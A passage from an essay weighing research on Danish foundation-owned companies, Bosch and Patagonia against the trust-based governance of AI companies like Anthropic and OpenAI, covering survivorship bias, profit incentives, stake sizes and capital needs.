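These studies probably over-represent structures that survived. Thomsen and Rose left out companies that were not listed for all four years, and a researcher who starts from a current list of foundations will miss those that ruined their companies long ago. The studies also over-represent large companies. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) notes that most earlier research covered only the largest ones. Hansmann and Thomsen cite later work in which small foundation-owned companies were less profitable than their peers, while large ones were more profitable.

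Most industrial foundations are also entitled to a large share of their companies' profits. A foundation that pays for medical research has good reason to want a profitable company, even though its directors gain nothing personally. Anthropic's trust receives no dividends, so it lacks this reason to care about profit. Schröder and Thomsen found that performance fell as foundations' stakes rose to between 20% and 25% of the shares, and improved as stakes rose further. The OpenAI Foundation's initial 26% stake is near that low point, though this does not predict how OpenAI will perform. The finding suggests that results for majority owners may not apply to trustees with little or no equity.

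The foundations' purposes are also usually easier to reconcile with profit. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint company, puts the company's continuation first and lets the foundation give away what remains. The partnership that controls Bosch similarly aims to preserve the business. Directors can serve such a purpose and succeed commercially at the same time. Patagonia's environmental purpose could conflict with profit more often, but its trust has held the votes only since 2022.

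AI companies also need money much faster than the foundation-controlled companies in the 2025 study, which were 68 years old on average. The Danish companies in the study relied heavily on their own capital. A foundation that refuses to sell shares can wait for profits to pay for the next factory, but an AI company that waits may lose access to computing power.

None of the companies in these studies is known to have raced rivals to build a technology its own leaders thought could be catastrophic. If Carlsberg delays a new beer by six months, it loses some sales, but a rival's beer coming out first doesn't endanger anyone.
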